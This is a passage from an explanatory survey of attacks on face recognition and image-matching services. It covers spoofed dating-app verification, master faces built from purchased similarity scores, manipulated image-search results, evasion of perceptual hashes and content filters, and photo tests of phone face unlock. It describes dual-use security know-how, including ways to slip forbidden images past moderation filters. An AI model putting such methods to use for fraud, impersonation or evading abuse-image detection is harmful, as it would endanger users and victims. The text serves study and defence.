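Kim and colleagues counted a success only if Amazon's service matched the generated face to the target and its attribute classifier also detected the intended trait. With the better of two image generators and gender as the trait, the attack succeeded 86% to 94% of the time at Amazon's default threshold of 80 out of 100. At 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded 4.5% to 13.7% of the time. On a set of celebrity portraits, with race as the trait, the highest rates were 99.2% at the default threshold and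 41.0% at 99. Both thresholds are strict, since Paik and Hwang later measured a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 at a score of about 69 on this service.

The attack's success depended mostly on access to the target service's scores. Without them, the attacker had to rely on transfer, and the best success rate at the default threshold was 48% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 0.01% on FairFace, a more diverse collection. With scores, the rate on FairFace rose to 94%. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of transfer to the training data of public networks, which consist mostly of white faces. The outputs of two networks differ more for kinds of faces that were rare in their training data, so a copy made using one network is less likely to work on the other. Scores from the target service let the attacker correct for this difference.

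### Verification badges on dating apps

Kim and colleagues then tested their pictures outside the cloud account, on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They turned their own selfies into pictures that differed in traits such as gender, and registered profiles with them. Each app ran its real-time face check on the researcher and gave the profile a verification badge, although the pictured face belonged to no real person. Bumble and Badoo are publicly known customers of Amazon's service. Tinder's supplier is unconfirmed, and Kim and colleagues call the attack on Tinder only partially effective.

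The badge is meant to show other users that a profile's pictures are of the person behind it, so a false one would be useful in a romance scam. The researchers tested the attack only with their own faces and withheld the detailed results until the paper was accepted. The badges show that the attack can work on finished apps, but not how often it succeeds.

Better liveness detection would not have stopped the attack, because the person in front of the app's camera was live and undisguised. The weakness was that the user had supplied the reference picture. Huang's attendance machine has the same weakness. A bank that reads the reference portrait from a passport chip does not let its customers choose the picture.

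### The history of master faces

Huang's and Kim's attackers have a photograph of the person they want to match. An attacker with a master face doesn't need a photograph, because the master face might match whoever owns the account. Paik and Hwang trace master faces to the "wolf attack", a term biometrics researchers already used in 2007 for a sample that a system accepts as many different people.

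Nguyen and colleagues in 2020, and Shmelkin and colleagues in 2021, used evolutionary search to create master faces, each of which matches many people. In this method, a program generates faces, keeps those that match the most people in a collection, varies them and repeats the process. According to Nazari, the 2021 study reported a set of master faces that together matched 43.82% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

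Follow-up studies soon cast doubt on this. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), by Philipp Terhörst and colleagues, objected that the earlier experiments had used older networks and small test sets, and had barely tested master faces on networks other than the one that produced them. When Terhörst and colleagues tested them on other networks, the faces performed about as well as random strangers' faces. Paik and Hwang cite two more studies from 2022 that found master faces too dependent on one network to work against another. Researchers went back to treating the FMR as the realistic measure of the risk from an attacker who has no photograph of the victim, sees only a yes-or-no answer, and gets a few tries.

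Nazari's report suggests how such large early numbers could arise. Nazari searched for nine embeddings that together match as many people as possible and tested them on one public network, always with the same photographs. The nine matched 47.2% of the people under one configuration and 0.23% under another. The configurations differed only in the method of aligning faces and in whether Nazari rounded the threshold to the looser or the stricter side. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99.6% throughout. At an FMR of about 1 in 1,000, nine random faces would match up to 0.9% of people, so the search gained nothing under the safer configuration. Nazari did not test a commercial service or publish the report in a journal or at a conference, but the code is public, so anyone can check the claim.

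### How scores reveal the embeddings

Paik and Hwang accept that a master face depends on the network that produced it. They conclude that an attacker should build the face on the target's own network, which is possible when the target app rents that network from a commercial service. The obstacle is that Amazon provides scores but not embeddings.

The similarity scores are nearly as useful to an attacker as the embeddings. Take the three two-number embeddings from the bank example, (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, −0.28), and suppose that an attacker sees only their pairwise similarities: 0.96 for the first and second, 0.352 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. The attacker arbitrarily puts the first face at (1, 0). The second can then go at (0.96, 0.28), which gives the required similarity of 0.96. Only (0.352, 0.936) matches both scores for the third. None of these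 points is the true embedding, but together they are the true embeddings rotated and reflected, so every distance between them is correct.

The same works for longer embeddings. Let the columns of a matrix A be the hidden embeddings of the attacker's chosen faces. The table of their similarities is

S = AᵀA.

Standard methods find a matrix L with LᵀL = S. Any such L equals RA, where R is an unknown rotation, possibly with a mirror flip, that is the same for every face. Once enough faces have been placed, a new face's scores against them determine its position, much as distances to known landmarks determine a location on the ground.

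Paik and Hwang converted Amazon's confidence scores to cosine similarities using an S-shaped curve that earlier researchers had fitted. The conversion introduces errors, which they think are probably why the attack worked less well on Amazon than on public networks.

The attacker then searches the map for a few points that together have the most people within the match threshold. The map's unknown rotation doesn't matter, because rotating the map doesn't change who is near whom. Paik and Hwang mapped 93,431 people from a public training collection. Finding the best set of points is impractical for so many people, but repeatedly choosing the point that covers the most people not yet covered comes close. In theory, this covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice from the same candidates. An existing reconstruction method, which also works from scores, then turns each point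 into a picture of a face.

The attack is effective only because embeddings cluster. If they were spread evenly, each face would match the same share of people, equal to the false match rate (FMR), and thirty faces could cover at most thirty times the FMR. Any coverage above that limit comes from crowded regions, where the embedding of one well-placed face is close to those of many people.

All this cost about $100 because of Amazon's bulk pricing. Amazon charges the same to store a face as to run one comparison request, but a single request can check a face against 4,096 stored ones. Storing the collection cost about $94, and the comparisons cost about $5. Making the same comparisons one pair at a time would have cost about $18,700.

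### How much the master faces gained

Paik and Hwang report the largest improvement for ElasticFace, a public network, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 with five tries per account. The success rate rose from 0.008% with random strangers' faces to 0.076%, a 9.5-fold increase. The test collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains 13,233 photographs, so 0.076% is at most ten of them.

The table gives results for Amazon's service on that collection and on CASIA-WebFace, from which Paik and Hwang took one photograph of each of 10,572 people. Each percentage is the share of targets that at least one of the submitted faces matched.

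| FMR | Tries | Collection | Random strangers' faces | Master faces | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | CASIA-WebFace | 0.055% | 0.158% | 2.87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.78 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | CASIA-WebFace | 0.332% | 1.039% | 3.13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.57 |
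| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | CASIA-WebFace | 0.008% | 0.014% | 1.75 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.78 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | CASIA-WebFace | 0.045% | 0.153% | 3.40 |

The multiples for five tries at the stricter FMR, 6.57 and 1.75, differ so much because each is based on only a few matches. The rows for thirty tries at 1 in 10,000 are more reliable. On CASIA-WebFace, for example, master faces matched about 110 people and random faces about 35. In the earlier examples, the attacker with 10,000 accounts would expect to get into 80 to 100 of them instead of about 30, and the fraudster who spends $1 per account would expect a return of $4 to $5 instead of $1.50.

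Amazon's default threshold of 80 is stricter than any of these settings. Paik and Hwang measured an FMR of 1 in 10,000 at a score of 45 and 1 in 100,000 at a score of 69. They give no results for 80, but an app that keeps the default should have lower rates than those in the table.

Paik and Hwang also built master faces without buying scores, using a free network and the same coverage method, and tried them on Amazon's service. With thirty tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these untailored faces matched 0.47% and 0.57% of people in the two collections. They did better than random faces and transferred better than the 2022 work had led researchers to expect, but they matched little more than half as many people as the tailored faces. The results with five tries were less clear, as the untailored faces did worse than random ones on one collection but slightly better than the tailored set on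 the other.

Master faces also work against identification. Consider a door that opens for any of 1,000 employees, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Using the figures for thirty tries on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and treating the employees as independent, the chance that at least one try opens the door is

1 − (1 − 0.00114)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 68%

with master faces and about 34% with random ones. The second number shows that this setting, ten times looser than NIST's limit allows for such a gallery, was unsafe to begin with.

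The five master faces that Paik and Hwang show for Amazon's service look like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnic groups. Faces that look different to people can have similar embeddings. A human reviewer therefore has an advantage over the software, because a reviewer would be unlikely to accept a man's selfie for a woman's account.

### What a shared supplier changes

Kim and colleagues used scores from Amazon to prepare the pictures for their dating profiles. The pictures then worked on Bumble and Badoo, although neither service's operator was involved in preparing them. A dating company would have seen only a new user who uploaded a photograph and passed a face check.

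An attacker could use master faces to spread the cost over many more targets, because the same thirty pictures can be sent to every app that runs on the same network. Paik and Hwang did not try them on any live app, and they published only part of their code to limit misuse. An app's operator can choose a stricter threshold or allow fewer tries, but only the supplier can change a rented network. Retraining the network would move every face to a new position, so an attacker would probably have to buy a new map. This would protect all the supplier's customers at once.

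Switching suppliers may help less than it seems. Huang's pictures succeeded more than three quarters of the time against services from three companies, though they weren't tailored to any of them. The choice of supplier matters more against master faces, which were much less successful when they were made with a different network from the one under attack.

Paik and Hwang submitted their master faces as image files, without a liveness check. An attacker would have to show the face to a camera or inject it, which Paik and Hwang leave to future research. If a liveness check stopped 99% of such fakes, regardless of which face they showed, thirty tries on each of 10,000 accounts would open about one account instead of 80 to 100.

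Paik and Hwang also leave out account monitoring. Those 10,000 accounts would receive up to 300,000 log-in attempts, nearly all of them unsuccessful and all using the same thirty faces. They assume a limit on tries, which they say a service may reset after a while, but they do not study how soon an operator would notice the pattern. The supplier might also notice the preparation, in which one customer stores more than 90,000 strangers' faces. The dating-app attack would be much harder to spot this way, because it takes one account, one uploaded picture and one genuine selfie.

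## Experiments on image search engines and cloud image classifiers

The dating-app attack worked because the user chose one of the two pictures that the app compared. An image search engine also lets anyone choose one of the pictures it compares, and it shows the results at once. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested how an attacker could manipulate the results of Google, Bing, TinEye, Yandex and a Chinese shopping site. Others tested cloud services that label pictures or filter out forbidden ones.

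### Changing a list instead of a label

A classifier returns a label such as "cat", often with a confidence score. An attacker can see exactly when the label changes and, if there is a score, watch it fall. A search engine returns an ordered list of pictures, usually without scores. The attacker may want to remove certain pictures from the list, add one, or reorder those already there. In the tests on live engines, the researchers altered the picture they searched with, which moves its embedding or hash away from some stored pictures and towards others.

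A list without scores gives the attacker little guidance, since small changes to the query often leave it as it was. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, built a score out of the positions in the list. They gave each position a weight that roughly halves from one place to the next. With sixteen results, the first place counts for about 0.5, the second for 0.25 and the third for 0.125. After each change to the query, the attacker searches again and, for every original result still in the list, multiplies the weight of its old place by the weight of its new one:

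L = sum of (weight of old place × weight of new place).

An unchanged list scores about 0.33. If only the original first result remains, and it is now third, the score is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. A score of zero means that none of the original results is left and the attack has succeeded.

The attacker still needs to know which change to try next, so Li and colleagues trained a substitute network on the engine's search results. They searched with one arbitrary picture, then with ten of the results, then with ten results from each of those searches, and so on, for 1,111 searches in all. They used pairs of pictures from each list of results as training data, noting which one the engine ranked closer to the query. The attacker uses the substitute to choose a change, then checks the real engine's results to see whether it lowers L. An attacker runs the 1,111 searches only once, which averages about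 one per picture if there are 1,000 pictures to alter.

### Replacing the results on Bing and Google

Li and colleagues report that their attack on Bing Visual Search succeeded for 98% of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection, using an average of 33 queries per photograph. They counted an attack as successful if the results for the altered photograph had no picture in common with the results for the original. This criterion is generous for photographs of everyday things, because a search for a dog that returns a completely different set of dogs counts as a success even though the user has lost nothing.

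Their laboratory tests are more informative because the pictures had labels. The attack reduced the share of searches in which the first result showed the right item from 72% to 1.6% for eBay products, from 64% to 0.8% for clothes and from 61% to 16% for birds. Three older attacks designed for classifiers succeeded on at most 4% of the bird pictures, even with up to 10,000 queries each.

The attack was less effective on the bird collection because that collection has about 59 photographs of each species, while the eBay collection has about five of each product. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may fail when the index holds many relevant pictures. It is therefore better suited to hiding one particular design than a common subject. They give the example of a copyright check that looks for a protected design among the nearest matches, but they did not test the attack on one in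 operation.

In 2019, Li, Ji and colleagues tried a less demanding attack on Google Images, described in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*. They computed a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph, and tested it on 100 photographs from two collections of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. When they searched with the altered photographs, 62.85% of the results that Google had returned for the clean ones were missing.

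The 62.85% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no list of correct answers for Google, so a missing result may have been replaced by an equally good one. They also report no comparison with random noise of the same strength. In their laboratory tests, a pattern computed on one network reduced result quality by only 8% to 24% on a network of a different design. Google's network probably differed from theirs as well, so part of the 62.85% may be turnover that any small change would have caused.

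### Hiding where a picture came from

People use reverse image search to find earlier copies of a picture, for example to check a news photograph or to see whether a dating profile uses someone else's portrait. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tried to defeat such searches by attacking perceptual hashes. They looked for changes that flip many bits of the hash but score as minor on a formula designed to imitate human vision. They couldn't see the search engines' hashes, so they tuned their pictures to pHash, a widely used public method, and relied on the attack transferring to the search engines.

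In local tests, four other hashing methods failed to find the original in 32% to 66% of searches that used pictures tuned to fool pHash. When the researchers also stretched the pictures slightly, the failure rate rose to between 72% and 84%.

The main test used 50 portraits of models that many websites had already copied. A weaker version of the attack had given mixed results on five portraits, so the researchers strengthened it, partly by stretching the pictures further. They then checked up to 50 results per search by hand. The table shows how often a true copy appeared among the first ten results and what share of the results was irrelevant.

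| Engine | True copy in first ten, original | True copy in first ten, altered | Irrelevant results, original | Irrelevant results, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

TinEye gives the clearest result, since it found every portrait before the attack and none afterwards. Hao and colleagues also count the attack on Bing as a complete success, but Bing had already missed two thirds of the unaltered portraits. Yandex returned about fifteen times as many results for the altered portraits as for the originals. Most were irrelevant, but a true copy still appeared in the first ten more than half the time.

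Hao and colleagues also tried the attack on a picture that had misled people. After the 2020 US presidential election, a cropped video image spread online with the claim that it showed a Pennsylvania election worker filling out ballots. According to the newspaper report that the researchers cite, the worker was copying damaged ballots as the procedure required, and the full image showed observers from both parties standing nearby. A search with the cropped picture returned 160 results on Google and four on TinEye, and both lists included the newspaper's report. The first altered version returned 11 results on Google and none on TinEye, and a more strongly altered version returned none on either.

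Hao and colleagues have shown that a provenance check can fail on a picture of political interest. They made the altered versions themselves, so the case is not evidence that propagandists use the method. A fact-checker could also search for the words of the claim or for the original video, and neither search depends on the picture's hash.

### Missed copies and false matches of illegal images

Hao and colleagues mention filters that use perceptual hashes to find known images of child sexual abuse, but they did not test one. One can reasonably infer from tests on ordinary pictures that such filters could miss altered copies, because they also have to tolerate small changes but not large ones. However, someone attacking a search engine sees the results and can try again with little risk, whereas someone who tests a platform's filter with an illegal picture may learn only that the upload failed,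 and the platform may report them to the police.

An attacker might also want the opposite error, called a collision, in which two different pictures have the same hash. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a car's number plate, or added a small flag to a picture, without changing the hash. A service that used the hash to authenticate pictures would have accepted the altered versions.

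The best-known collisions involve Apple's NeuralHash. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare pictures being uploaded to iCloud with hashes of known abuse images. NeuralHash used a neural network to turn each picture into a 96-bit hash. A developer found the network in software already installed on Apple's devices and showed how to extract it, and others soon published pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Two such pictures would almost never share all 96 bits by chance. Anyone with a copy of the network, however, could calculate a match using the same kind of gradient steps that fool a face recogniser.

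Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, that a second hash on its servers would check the matches, and that its staff would review an account only after about thirty matches. To incriminate an innocent person, an attacker would have needed the hashes of known illegal images and a way to put about thirty colliding pictures into the victim's library. Those pictures would also have had to match under the second hash and mislead the human reviewers. Collisions were demonstrated, but nobody demonstrated the full attack. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without putting it into use, so the harm to users remained hypothetical.

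### Reordering a shop's results

Shopping sites let customers search with a photograph, and products near the top of the results get more clicks. In 2021, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tried to rearrange the top results without removing any of them (*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*). They chose the first few products, picked a random new order for them, and altered the query picture to produce that order.

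Some orders are impossible. Suppose that the embeddings of products A, B and C lie on a straight line at positions 0, 1 and 2. A query whose results come out as A, C, B would have to be closer to A than to C, which puts it below 1 on that line. It would also have to be closer to C than to B, which puts it above 1.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured partial success by comparing the products in pairs. A pair scores +1 if it appears in the attacker's order and −1 if it is reversed or if either product has dropped out of the visible results. If the average score is τ, the share of pairs in the attacker's order is

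(1 + τ) / 2.

They tested the image search of JD, a large Chinese online retailer, and Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, using up to 100 queries per attempt. The table converts their average scores into shares of pairs. An unaltered list would agree with a random order on half the pairs, on average.

| Products to reorder | JD | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 73% |
| 10 | 59% | 58% |
| 25 | 52% | 50% |

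The attack clearly affected the order of five products but had almost no effect on the order of 25. Individual attempts varied widely, with some on JD putting all five products in the intended order and the worst putting only 20% of the pairs in that order. On JD the researchers changed each colour value by no more than 1 step out of 255, because larger changes tended to push the chosen products off the list. Such a small change is probably enough because the top products are almost equally similar to the query.

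Zhou and colleagues argue that a dishonest seller could gain sales this way, but they measured only the order of the results. The seller would also have to persuade customers to search with the altered picture. Zhou and colleagues suggest planting such pictures on fraudulent web pages, but a customer who photographs a jacket in the street would not use one. Sellers could more directly alter the photographs in their own listings to make their products appear in other people's searches. The experiments on JD and Bing did not test this approach.

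### Image labels and content filters

Cloud companies also sell services that name what is in a picture. In early attacks on these classifiers, researchers tried to keep their changes to each picture small, which could take a very large number of queries. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, cite a query attack that succeeded 95.5% of the time but needed 104,342 queries on average, which would have cost about $157 per picture at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They also cite a much simpler attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, in which the service mislabeled pictures once random specks covered, on average, 14.25% of the image.

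Goodman and Wei tested whether an attacker could fool cloud image classifiers without calculating anything. They took 100 photographs of cats and applied four ordinary distortions: grainy noise, black and white specks, rotation, and reduction to a single colour or to grey. They sent the results to classifiers run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. An attempt succeeded if "cat" was no longer the top label. With suitable settings, the distortions succeeded nearly every time on three services and about half the time on Amazon's. They suspect that Amazon cleaned up the images before classifying them. Both worked at Baidu, which sells a competing service that they did not test.

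Microsoft's service ranked "cat" first for only 58 of the 100 unaltered photographs. An attacker who changed nothing would therefore have had a 42% success rate against it. The other three services recognised at least 97, so their failures are due to the distortions.

The companies that sell image classifiers also sell filters for violent or pornographic pictures, and fooling these can do more harm than fooling a classifier about cats. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested such filters from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as filters that detect politicians. Simple processing, such as adding noise, removing colour or changing the brightness, got pictures past every filter with a success rate of 100%. Three more elaborate attacks, which needed up to a few thousand queries, had success rates from 8% to 100%. On Alibaba's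 service, they got past the violence filter 49% to 72% of the time and the pornography filter 12% to 36% of the time.

The crudest method did best here, as the grid of black lines did in one row of the 2025 face recognition challenge. Someone who spreads a forbidden picture needs viewers to recognise what it shows, which they can do even when the picture is grey or very noisy. Most laboratory studies limit how far the picture may change, but that limit does not apply to this attacker.

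These tests show that forbidden content could get past the filters as sold, but not how much would have reached the public, since a website can add its own checks and human moderators. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which acknowledged them.

### Whether the older results still hold

An operator can't judge how a service performs today from a 2019 or 2021 success rate, because providers can replace their networks, hashes and preprocessing without notice. The results for simple distortions are the most likely to be out of date, because developers can add grey, rotated and noisy pictures to the training data. Goodman and Wei found that this kind of training, combined with noise filters, worked well against the distortions they had used.

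The calculated attacks exploit a more persistent weakness. Salvatore and colleagues did not test a search engine, but CLIP rated their noise-like images as closer to a caption than real photographs were, which suggests that search with joint embeddings of pictures and text has the same weakness. Such search may also give attackers a more practical target, because customers would not have to search with a picture that the attacker had prepared. A seller could alter a listing photograph so that its embedding moves towards the words "red armchair", and customers who typed those words would see the listing.

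Query limits slow some of these attacks. JD allowed each user 500 queries a day, enough for five attempts like those of Zhou and colleagues. Hao and colleagues' method avoids such a limit because the attacker prepares the pictures on a local computer.

### Altering one's own photographs

Some researchers use adversarial examples to protect people from face recognition. Companies and individuals can collect portraits from social media and search them for a face, so a person might alter each photograph before posting it. The alteration should stop a face recogniser from identifying the person but leave them recognisable to friends.

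*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the editing people already do for fun. The user asks in words for a change, such as lipstick, glasses or red hair, and an image generator makes it. During the last steps of generation, the program also moves the picture's embedding towards that of a chosen stranger. It uses three face networks to calculate this shift, and the researchers tested the result on a fourth.

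At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the edited pictures matched the stranger 86.5% of the time on a set of 1,000 celebrity portraits and 75.6% on another of 332. Unaltered portraits did so 10.4% and 2.8% of the time. To test identification, the researchers searched a gallery containing another photograph of each of 500 people, along with the four strangers the tool imitated. The chosen stranger ranked first in 58.5% of searches and in the top five in 86.0%.

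These figures measure impersonation, but the user wants to avoid recognition. In verification, Wang and colleagues counted a success when the edited picture matched the stranger, but the user is protected only when it no longer matches the user's other photographs. A picture can match both people, as Huang's pictures for the attendance machine often did. In a search, the stranger may rank first and the user second, and anyone looking through the list would recognise the user's face. The stranger may also be a real person, who would then appear in searches for somebody else.

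Wang and colleagues also tested the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. They report that the edited pictures received higher average similarity scores with the stranger than pictures from other tools did. They give no success rate at either service's threshold, so the scores don't show how often a real check would have given the wrong result.

A more basic objection to every tool of this kind is that the user has to choose the alteration before publishing the photograph and cannot change copies that others have already saved. The operator of a face search service can keep those copies for years and process them again whenever a better network appears. Tests on today's networks therefore cannot show whether a photograph will stay protected.

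The number of photographs makes this worse. Suppose that someone has posted 100 altered portraits and that a later network sees through 5% of them, independently of each other. The chance that all 100 still protect their owner is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

One recognisable portrait may be enough to connect a name with a face, even if the user didn't post it. It could be an old school photograph or a friend's holiday picture. Better networks would help banks resist impersonation, but they could also expose the people in altered photographs.

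The tools can still help for a limited time. A stalker who runs a single search on today's software may fail to find the person, and a company that collects millions of faces may not bother to reprocess old pictures. Someone who would be in danger if a recogniser identified them five years from now is safer not publishing the photograph.

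## Tests on finished phones, cameras and apps

People who post photographs can alter every pixel first, but someone who walks past a security camera can change only their face, their clothes and whatever they carry. A thief with a stolen phone may have only a picture of its owner to hold up to the camera. Researchers, consumer organisations and security companies have tried such attacks on working products. These tests include the camera, the liveness check and the surrounding software, which most experiments on image files leave out. But many involve only a few people or devices, and a tester who sees only whether a lock opens often can't tell which part of the product failed.

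### From a calculated pattern to a camera image

An attacker who wants to wear a calculated pattern has to print or paint it first, and printers get some colours wrong. The pattern then bends around the face, the light tints it, the wearer turns their head, and the camera blurs and compresses the image. Any of these changes can ruin a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, point out that the attacker can't alter the background either, so a sticker or a pair of glasses has to produce the whole effect.

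Researchers prepare for this by trying each candidate pattern under many simulated conditions while they optimise it, a method known as expectation over transformation. Let c be one set of conditions, such as dim light with the head slightly turned, and let c(x + δ) be the picture that a camera would take of the altered face under those conditions. To impersonate a victim whose template is t, the attacker looks for the δ with the highest average, over many randomly chosen conditions c, of

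sim(f(c(x + δ)), t).

Suppose the match threshold is 0.25. One pattern scores 0.60 from the front in good light, 0.10 in dim light and 0.14 with the head turned, an average of 0.28. Another scores 0.32, 0.30 and 0.31 in the same conditions, an average of 0.31. An attacker who optimises for a single photograph taken from the front in good light would choose the first pattern, even though it fails in the other two conditions. An attacker who optimises for the average score would choose the second, which passes in all three.

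When designing patterns to be printed, researchers usually penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, because printers and cameras lose fine detail. This leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so attackers often compensate by covering more of the face. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which increasing sticker coverage from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels raised the success rate from 10% to 90%.

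A camera at a door typically keeps taking pictures until it recognises someone, so an impersonator needs only one picture to match, while a dodger has to go unrecognised in all of them. If an attack works in 20% of pictures, and the pictures are independent, an impersonator gets at least one match in three pictures 49% of the time, and a dodger escapes recognition in all three 0.8% of the time. Successive pictures of the same person resemble each other, so the real gap between the two success rates is smaller.

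### Trials with paint, glasses, masks and light

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 volunteers to test whether face networks would still recognise them. A program had chosen the colours, widths and angles that most reduced the similarity between photographs of the same person. The patterns took 5 to 10 minutes to paint. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances.

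Before painting the patterns on people, the researchers used an image generator to add them to existing photographs. The table shows how often, on average, ten networks still recognised two photographs as the same person in each test.

| Pattern | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes in a limited range of colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons in any colour | 26.2% | 80.2% |

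The pattern that worked best on the generated images also worked best on painted faces, but it was far less effective there, preventing recognition only about 20% of the time. That figure is an average across networks that differed widely. One recognised 49% of the faces with chevrons, while another recognised 97%.

The test conditions favoured the networks because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers had set each network's threshold using unpainted pictures of the same people from the same day. Paint might work better against a system that searches a large gallery using grainy security footage. Several volunteers also reported that Face ID would not unlock their iPhones while they wore the paint, but these reports do not involve anyone unlocking another person's phone. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Apple uses a strict threshold, though they did not count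 the attempts.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths while its screen showed a pattern calculated for their own face. For each method of making patterns, every volunteer tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials. The best method prevented the camera from recognising the volunteer in 56% of trials. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect.

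The same camera test included a pattern that Zolfi and colleagues published in 2022, which prevented recognition 28% of the time. In the original trial, they printed the pattern on fabric face masks, and their camera system identified only 3.34% of the people who wore one. The later test used a phone screen and a different camera, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that a pattern's success rate in one set-up is a poor guide to its success rate in another.

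These were all dodging attacks. Dodging could help someone on a watchlist avoid recognition, but at a locked door it only keeps an authorised person out, whereas impersonation would let an attacker in. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested impersonation with printed spectacle frames on three people, against face recognition networks whose workings they knew fully. One network misidentified one wearer as a chosen actress in about 88% of photographs, but another wearer as a chosen actor in only about 16%. With so few people, the results can depend more on who is chosen as attacker and victim than on the method.

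Other researchers use infrared light, which cameras can record but people can't see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) reports a success rate of over 70%, but this was how often a computer search found a light pattern that should work. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, the physical experiments involved one attacker and four successful targets. Their own attack uses glasses that shine a weak infrared laser into the camera. In one example, it reached a success rate of 80% within eight seconds, but they worked in a laboratory, and for the strongest version they assumed that the attacker knew the network, the face database and the camera.

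An attacker who has a photograph of the victim only has to get past the liveness check, because the photograph already matches the victim's face. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) lit printed portraits with coloured light to make a liveness network classify them as real people. They used a computer search to find suitable colours, relying only on the network's accept or reject decisions and simulating changes in brightness, angle and blur. The lit prints passed the liveness network more than 96% of the time, and passed a complete system of liveness check, image-quality check and face comparison 88% of the time.

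A bystander would notice a portrait under coloured light, but many doors and kiosks are unattended. Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, who considered crude attacks that anyone can carry out more dangerous to commercial systems than invisible changes that require expertise.

Some researchers photograph faces on a laptop screen instead of recruiting volunteers. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) does this with pictures of 50 people to test whether interference with a phone's camera disrupts recognition. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses the same approach for an attack based on an optical illusion. A face on a screen does not move, so other laboratories can repeat the experiment exactly.

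*Ghost Attack* argues that using live people in its tests would not change its conclusions, partly because the presentation attack detectors it tested wrongly rejected fewer than 6.67% of the unaltered pictures. But those pictures were photographs of a screen, a kind of fake that such detectors are supposed to catch. Detectors that accept more than 93% of them are probably easier to fool than the liveness check in a good phone.

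Tests in everyday conditions are much rarer than laboratory tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite 26 studies in which researchers controlled the lighting, distance and camera, but only four that tested complete products, such as phones or payment apps, in uncontrolled surroundings.

### Unlocking phones with a photograph

Consumer organisations run a simpler test on many more products, holding a photograph of the owner in front of a locked phone. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that a printed photograph unlocked 133 of the 208 phones that the British organisation Which? had tested since October 2022. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* covered these results in April 2026. In July 2026, TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* reported similar figures from the Dutch Consumers'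 Association (Consumentenbond).

The table also includes an early round of tests from each organisation. The source for the Dutch round is The Star's *It's easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition, test finds* (2019), and the source for the British round is Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*.

| Tester and period | Phones tested | Unlocked by a photograph | Share |
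|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, first round from August 2022 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026, phones still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

In Which? tests, 53% of phones failed in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Neither organisation tests a random sample, so part of the rise since 2019 may come from the choice of models. The rows also overlap in time and brands, so adding them up would count some models twice. Even so, a printed photo could get past the face unlock on most of the new phones in these tests.

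The face network in these phones worked as trained, since the photograph does show the owner, but the liveness check failed. Speight explains that most Android phones, especially cheaper ones, use the ordinary front camera to take a flat picture of whoever is holding the phone. That picture can look much the same whether the camera is pointed at a person or at a photograph of that person.

Apple's Face ID and the systems on some expensive Android phones measure depth instead. They project thousands of invisible dots onto the face and use the dots' positions to calculate how far away each part is. This lets them distinguish a real face, whose nose is closer to the phone than its ears, from a flat print of any quality. A mask with the right shape could pass the depth measurement, and the photograph tests don't measure that risk.

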